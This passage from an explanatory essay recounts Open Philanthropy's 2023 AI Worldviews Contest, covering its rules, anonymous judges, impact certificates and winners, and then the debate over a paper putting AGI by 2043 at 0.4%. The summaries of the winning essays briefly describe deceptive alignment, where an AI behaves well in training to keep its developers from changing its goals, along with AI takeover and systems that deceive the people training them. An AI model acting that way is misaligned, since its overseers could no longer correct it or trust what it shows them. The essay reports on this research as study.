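Geoffrey Miller had also put a lot of time into a draft. Replying to Arel, he suggested that new funders offer $250,000 for the best essay, $150,000 for the second, $100,000 for the third, and ten further prizes of $50,000. He had always thought it unlikely that anyone would win the $1.5 million, because that required a very large change of mind, and he considered smaller prizes a more realistic incentive. His plan would have cost a fixed $1 million, about five times what the Future Fund had guaranteed. It would also have removed the original contest's unusual feature, because the judges would have ranked the essays and could have awarded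 every prize without changing their minds.

### Who should be rescued first?

The prize was one of many broken funding commitments that another funder could have chosen to cover in November 2022. Colbourn thought it was worth saving, perhaps with smaller awards, because effective altruists needed answers to its questions to decide where to put their money. He had already asked Holden Karnofsky whether Open Philanthropy would take it on.

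A commenter called Geuss asked why the prize was any more important than the fund's other obligations. Geuss argued that the fund should share any assets it had left openly and fairly among everyone it owed, since many of the projects that had lost promised funding had as much merit as the prize or more.

Colbourn called this reasonable, but said he wanted to persuade the largest grantmakers that the risk from AGI was well above 35%. If Open Philanthropy already believed that, he was satisfied. If its estimates were close to the Future Fund's, he considered the contest very important. He said even someone with a much lower estimate should want the information.

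Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, then cited a survey he had run the year before. He had asked for the probability that the future would be drastically worse because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended, and four members of Open Philanthropy's staff answered 50%, 50%, 35% and 6%. He warned that four people might not represent the organisation. His question, unlike the prize's, did not assume AGI by 2070.

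These answers weaken Colbourn's first reason for a rescue, because two of the four already held the view he wanted to spread, but they support his second reason rather well. Moving a person from 6% to 50% takes about four bits of evidence, nearly as much as moving Beckstead from 15% to 75%. If colleagues with access to the same research could differ by that much, an argument that settled the matter would have been valuable to their employer. Bensinger also reported that Cotra's median guess for AGI was 18 years away, or about 2040. That implies a chance of more than 50% by 2043, above the prize's 45% threshold.

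Jason gave a different reason to put the contest first. He argued that withdrawing a grant for future work is unfair, but that refusing to pay for work already done is worse and does more damage to future incentives. He admitted it was unclear how this applied to a prize, and thought a funder might honour the work in some way without awarding the full prizes.

Entrants had worked without any promise of payment, and most would have earned nothing even if FTX had survived. Some grantees, by contrast, had acted on a promise of money before any arrived. Kettnaker had enrolled for a PhD he could not otherwise afford, and a funder who paid only for completed work would not have funded him. Geuss therefore had the stronger case on fairness. Colbourn argued from the value of the answers, which is a good reason to pay for new work on the same questions but does not give the existing entrants any special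 claim to the money.

Open Philanthropy's decision fell somewhere between the two positions. It did not want the entrants' effort to go to waste and wanted to encourage more work of the same kind, so it offered them a new contest to enter. It did not take on any of the Future Fund's obligations to them.

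## The contest that replaced it

Open Philanthropy announced its AI Worldviews Contest on 21 November 2022, ten days after FTX filed for bankruptcy. It had not yet set a deadline or prize amounts. It said there would be less prize money, different judges and different criteria for winning, but it expected entrants to be able to adapt their existing work easily. In December it confirmed that work first published on or after 23 September would be eligible. The Future Fund had announced its prize on that date, so people who had already posted their entries could reuse them.

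*Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023) set out the terms in March. Entries closed on 31 May, and Open Philanthropy named the winners at the end of September.

| | Future Fund, 2022 | Open Philanthropy, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | AGI by 2043; AGI by 2100; catastrophe if AGI arrives by 2070 | AGI by 2043; catastrophe if AGI arrives by 2070 |
| Largest award | $1.5 million | $50,000 |
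| Total money | No overall total; at least $195,000 | $225,000 for six entries |
| How to win | Move a probability past a fixed line, or win a smaller award for useful work | Get the highest score for changing judges' beliefs and clarifying concepts |
| Judges | The fund's team, with superforecasters as a check | Anonymous staff and contractors |
| Reading policy | Entries with many votes or a recommendation | Every entry |
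| Time allowed | Three months | Twelve weeks, after about 15 weeks' notice |

The largest award was a thirtieth of the old one, yet the new contest guaranteed $30,000 more in total.

### Scores instead of thresholds

According to Open Philanthropy's *AI Worldviews Contest Official Rules*, judges gave each essay two scores out of ten. The first, worth 67% of the total, measured how far the essay changed a judge's beliefs about AGI by 2043 or the threat from AGI. The second, worth 33%, measured how well it clarified the concepts behind those beliefs.

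This fixed several problems Nuño Sempere had found in the Future Fund's schedule. Two essays that each moved a judge a little could both score well, and nobody could miss out by falling just short of a threshold. It also weakened the temptation Jay Bailey had described, to argue for 36% instead of 30%, although a bigger change of mind still earned more points. Schukraft and Favaloro added that an essay could help by changing the shape of a judge's probability distribution without moving its centre, or by identifying a crux. That left some room for arguments like David Johnston's, which were about the reasons behind a probability.

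The new contest also had judges read every entry, as Finngoeslong had asked. One or two judges would read each essay without knowing who wrote it and pass every good-faith entry to a second round, in which up to four judges would choose at least 24 finalists. Up to eight judges would then pick the winners. Entrants submitted their essays through a form and did not have to publish them, so Forum votes no longer determined which essays the judges read.

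To count as a good-faith entry, an essay had to be at least 500 words long, address the question directly, contain no AI-generated argument and engage critically with the academic literature. The last condition could have excluded some of the people the Future Fund most wanted to hear from, because an expert who thinks worrying about AGI is foolish may never have read the literature on it. Essays over 5,000 words could lose points because the judges expected to find them harder to engage with.

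The twelve-week entry period was slightly shorter than the Future Fund's, but anyone who started when Open Philanthropy first announced the contest had 27 weeks to work on an entry. People who had started in September had more than eight months, which addressed most of Linch's objection about time.

The questions still excluded most of the arguments that Michael Dickens and weeatquince had wanted to make. An essay arguing that AI risk is real but too expensive to reduce would not have answered either one. Steven Cuppen, commenting on the November announcement, objected that the Future Fund's contest had neglected the concentration of power. He thought people could cause catastrophes with AI well short of AGI and wanted the new contest to cover such catastrophes, but Open Philanthropy kept the question about loss of control.

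### A panel nobody could name

Open Philanthropy kept the judges anonymous so that entrants would not write for one person. Entrants therefore knew even less about their judges' cruxes than Oliver Habryka had known about Beckstead's. They had the organisation's published research and the ranges of the judges' probabilities, which were roughly 10% to 45% for AGI by 2043 and 5% to 50% for catastrophe.

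The judges' estimates ranged from 5% to 50%, a gap of 4.2 bits of evidence. This is slightly more than the gap between 15% and 75%, the largest change of mind for which the Future Fund had offered a prize in the first contest, at $1.5 million. An essay that argued convincingly for 20% would have had to raise one judge's estimate and lower another's.

David Thorstad, who had asked the Future Fund for less worried judges, now asked Open Philanthropy for outside judges. Schukraft, who shared his concern about groupthink, expected most entries to come from people with the same basic outlook as the staff, and feared that the judges might miss an excellent point made in an unfamiliar style. But he thought an outsider could not easily judge whether an essay had changed Open Philanthropy's thinking.

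Thorstad replied that the arguments Open Philanthropy finds compelling may not be the ones that are compelling. He said a foundation that offers a scientific prize normally puts at most one or two of its own people on the judging panel and allows at least six months for original research. A commenter called Larks said that if a social conservative were among the judges, an entrant could win with arguments that appealed to her but left Open Philanthropy unmoved, and the organisation would learn nothing. David Mathers suggested that Open Philanthropy could instead commit to acting on a diverse group's verdict.

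Larks was right about how to measure a change in the organisation's own beliefs. Mathers's proposal meets that objection, but it would have given outsiders some control over a large budget, which is a lot to expect from an essay contest. The Future Fund's more modest compromise was a panel of superforecasters who could recommend awards for entries the fund had rejected. The 2023 contest had no equivalent, so in this respect it protected dissenting entrants less than the first contest did.

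### Selling a share of an essay

The contest had six prizes, so most entrants would earn nothing. Manifund, a site for funding charitable projects, tried to help them with *impact certificates*, which in this contest were shares in any prize money an essay won. It offered to buy 5% of every good-faith entry for $50. Entrants who accepted would keep the $50 even if they lost, but would give up $2,500 of a $50,000 first prize if they won one.

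Critics of earlier contests had complained that prize money fell too steeply below the winners, leaving good work unpaid and discouraging people from entering. Manifund's offer of $50 for 5% of an essay's winnings was a small remedy. With 135 entries, the average essay's share of the $225,000 was $1,667, so 5% was worth about $83. An author with average prospects would have given up an expected $83 for a certain $50, which may be a fair price for certainty but does not pay for weeks of research.

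The larger sums would have to come from other investors. Manifund recommended that authors sell 10% to 20% of their potential winnings. It calculated that an essay with a 5% chance of winning at each of the three prize levels was worth $5,625, so a 20% stake would sell for $1,125. At first, only accredited investors, who must meet income, wealth or professional tests under American law, could buy shares. Manifund later let other people buy them, but they had to donate any returns to charity. Open Philanthropy was not a partner in the scheme, though it confirmed that authors could sell part of their winnings.

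### The six winners

Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, reported 135 submissions. One winning essay was mainly about when AGI would arrive, and the other five were about risk.

The essay on timing, *AGI and the EMH*, won Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow one of the two $50,000 first prizes. EMH stands for the efficient-market hypothesis, the theory that prices already reflect what traders know. People have less reason to save if they expect AI to soon make them much richer or kill them, so either expectation should raise long-term interest rates. Rates were too low to suggest that traders expected either outcome within 30 years. The essay treated this as a reason to think that transformative AI was further off than many people in the field believed, unless the traders were wrong.

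Several readers were surprised that it won. Daniel Eth thought it was obvious, without looking at interest rates, that markets did not expect AGI. Matthew Barnett agreed about the markets but questioned the link to rates, because investors who expected longer lives or enormous returns might save *more*, which would push rates down. His objection is more serious than Eth's, since if rates could move either way, a low rate is weak evidence of what traders expect. Ted Sanders, another entrant, defended a modest version of the argument. He thought the disbelief of people with a lot of money at stake was some evidence that AGI was not close, though they might well be wrong.

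Quintin Pope won the other first prize for *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. A "sharp left turn" is a sudden jump in an AI's abilities that outpaces the methods for keeping it aligned. People who expect one often point to humans, whose abilities shot ahead of those of other animals. Pope argued that this happened because animals could pass on very little of what they learned until humans developed culture, a bottleneck that AI developers do not face. He also considered two ways in which AI might still improve suddenly and thought people could manage both, so his essay supported a lower estimate of the risk. A commenter, Max H, objected that the original warning concerned systems of human ability or above, which could think about their own training and deceive the people running it. Such systems could be dangerous even if their abilities had grown smoothly.

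The second prizes, of $37,500, also went to essays that argued for a lower estimate of the risk. David Wheaton's *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* considers AI that behaves well during training only so that its developers won't change its real goals. It argues that a model would probably understand what its trainers wanted before it could scheme in this way, so training would tend to give it the intended goal. Zach Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* uses *reference classes*, groups of comparable cases whose outcomes give a starting probability for a new one. Zach Stein-Perlman called this very weak evidence even if the essay was basically right. Nobody has built AGI before, so the result depends heavily on which cases count as comparable.

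Michael Cohen won a third prize of $25,000 for *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. He argued that an AI that only learns to copy people is unlikely to do something as extreme as wiping out humanity, because the people it copies would not. This also lowers the risk, but only for systems trained that way. The argument no longer applies if a developer goes on to train the same system to achieve results by whatever means work.

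The other third prize went to Alex Bates for *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, the essay that reached 1.6% by simulating combinations of survey answers. Jaime Sevilla, whose work on averaging forecasts had featured in the original debate, commented that Bates's main mistake was treating the steps as independent, rather than his choice of average. He thought Bates should have taken each respondent's total and combined those. This gives 2.3% if each total is the product of the person's answers for the steps, and 23.2% if it is their direct answer. The choice between them depends on which total better represents what people believed.

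All six winning essays argued that there was less reason to worry about AI or more time before it arrived. Sanders had expected three winners on each question, and said it would have been useful to know whether the judges cared more about risk. A commenter called Muireall recommended three entries that did not win: Marius Hobbhahn's revision of Cotra's model, Kiel Brennan-Marquez's essay on whether misaligned AI might cooperate with people or simply ignore them, and Matt Beard's essay questioning how much anyone can learn about future AI by reasoning from so little data. Geoffrey Miller had argued that a moral backlash against the AI industry might slow its progress.

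### Essays that began under the Future Fund

Bates's essay certainly began as work for the cancelled prize, because it appeared in October 2022 and addressed the fund's risk question. Freitas-Groff's very probably did too, since he had used the comments on the Future Fund's announcement to look for collaborators on a project about reference classes. Halperin may already have had something in progress in November 2022, when he seconded a question about whether work published since 23 September would be eligible, but he did not say he had meant it for the Future Fund. The origins of the other three winning essays are uncertain.

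Some of the losing entries, including Hobbhahn's and porby's, also came from the first contest. porby's essay is a single but clear case of a prize producing work that probably would not otherwise exist, which Stein-Perlman doubted prizes did. porby had a part-time grant for AI safety and did all of that work as usual, taking the time to write the essay from an unrelated business. porby thought it extremely unlikely that the essay would have existed without a financial incentive. porby also said that a different prize had created a reason to hide information until the deadline so that the entry would look more original, but porby had published the information anyway.

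### How far the judges moved

Schukraft warned that the judges did not endorse everything in the winning essays and sometimes rewarded a clear argument for a conclusion they rejected. He could easily imagine a different panel choosing different winners. When Chris Leong asked how much less worried Open Philanthropy had become, Schukraft replied that its staff had no single view and that the essays had not moved the judges "a ton". He was not surprised that the winners were more sceptical than the judges, since Open Philanthropy had asked for the best challenges to the judges' worldview.

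That explains only part of the result. A judge who put the risk at 5% could have found a strong case for 50% very challenging. The pessimists may have written weaker essays, or the judges may have already heard their best arguments. Another reader asked whether any entry had changed a judge's mind in one of the ways the launch announcement listed, but got no answer in the thread.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought that most of the effort would go to waste unless readers knew which arguments the judges had found useful. The Future Fund's design would have been more informative. A $500,000 award for an essay on risk would have meant that Beckstead now put the risk at 7% or lower, or at 35% or higher. The Open Philanthropy prizes showed only which essays had ranked highest. Thorstad had predicted in March that a contest of this kind would do little to shift the group's views and might well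 reinforce them. Schukraft's answer supports the prediction that views would shift little, but giving prizes to six essays from the sceptical side is hard to reconcile with the prediction that the contest might reinforce them.

Outside the contest, Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for its report on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters had heard experts' worries about AI and hardly changed their minds. The award was 50% larger than a first prize in the contest. Schukraft called the results the best recent challenge to the organisation's view of AI. Open Philanthropy had not paid for the tournament, but in December 2022 it had recommended two grants to the institute, worth $6.3 million over three years.

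### Ten steps to 0.4%

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), by Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders, won no prize in the 2023 contest. Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI, though he was not speaking for it. They estimated the probability at 0.4%, a more extreme answer to the timing question than the Future Fund's largest prize had required. Accepting that estimate would have cut Beckstead's odds by a factor of about 62, or six bits, which is twice the number of bits needed for the $1.5 million prize.

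Allyn-Feuer and Sanders began by taking the contest's definition of AGI literally. AI had to be able to learn nearly all valuable tasks quickly and do them for about what a person costs, or less. A superhuman system that was too expensive would not count, nor would a cheap one with large gaps in its abilities. They then listed ten things that must all happen by 2043, and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened:

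| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody invents the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs under $25 for an hour of human-equivalent work | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enormously | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.7% |
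| Delays caused by AI itself do not | 90% | 0.7% |
| Wars do not | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics do not | 90% | 0.4% |
| Severe depressions do not | 95% | 0.4% |

The second step is about training time. If the first AGI appears in 2038, it has only about four years to learn almost every job. A computer can play millions of games of Go against itself overnight because it can simulate the board and work out who won, but a self-driving car has to learn partly from real roads, where feedback is slow and expensive. Sanders expected many jobs to be more like driving than Go.

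The third step lowers the total the most. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders guessed that a brain performs between 10²⁰ and 10²¹ operations a second, and that an early AGI might need from 10¹⁶ to 10²⁵. Over much of that range, the computing would cost far more than $25 an hour.

They admitted that multiplying ten probabilities is almost bound to give a low answer. Even ten steps at 85% each come to only 20%, which was Beckstead's figure. They therefore checked whether they had overlooked other routes to AGI or forgotten to assume at each step that the earlier ones had succeeded, and believed they had done neither. In their model, for example, a world on its way to AGI builds chip factories and power plants far faster than today's world does, and also has a higher risk of war.

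Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected mainly that success in one area can make up for failure in another. Very efficient algorithms, for instance, could make up for expensive chips. He compared the method to adding five random quantities and asking whether the total will be above average. The true chance is one in two, but requiring each quantity to be above average gives one in 32. Sanders answered that each of their probabilities already took the earlier steps into account. This deals with steps that influence one another, but it does not fully answer Christiano, because under their method, greatly exceeding one requirement still cannot make up for missing another.

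Christiano also thought the estimate for the brain was much too high. If it were right, he argued, matching human vision should take millions of times more computing power than anyone had ever used, yet AI already did as well as people on many visual tasks. Sanders said he could be persuaded to lower the estimate by a factor of 10 or 100, which would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the third step. That would bring the total to between 0.65% and 0.9%, still under 1%.

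Another researcher, Richard Ngo, won a larger concession. He pointed out that the last five steps allow extreme events to delay AGI but never to bring it forward, and suggested adding a probability that such an event speeds it up. Sanders agreed that this was reasonable and would give much higher estimates. He also accepted that the estimated risk from a war over Taiwan might be too high, because a world that had built chip factories everywhere would depend less on the island.

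The strict definition may have hurt the paper with the judges. In a footnote, Schukraft and Favaloro had written that their main interest was the threat from advanced AI, and had welcomed essays on related concepts. An AI that automated scientific research but could not work as a plumber might be just as dangerous, and the Future Fund would probably have counted it as AGI. Christiano expected such a system to speed up everything else on the list. Sanders expected a smaller effect, reasoning that a laboratory with 400 employees that automated half their work would in effect have 800, but would still have to wait for chips, money and experimental results.

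Allyn-Feuer and Sanders disagreed with Beckstead mostly about the next twenty years. They were much less sceptical about the longer term, putting the chance of transformative AGI by 2100 at 41%. That was lower than Beckstead's 60% but above the 30% needed for the $500,000 prize.

AI progress since 2023 mainly affects their first three steps. The rise in METR's time horizons makes 60% for the algorithms look too low, and may justify raising the next two steps as well. But even setting all three to 100% would raise the overall estimate to only 10.4%, just above the threshold at which the Future Fund would have paid $500,000. Reaching Beckstead's 20% would also take higher probabilities for robots, factories and political stability, or a different way of combining the steps.
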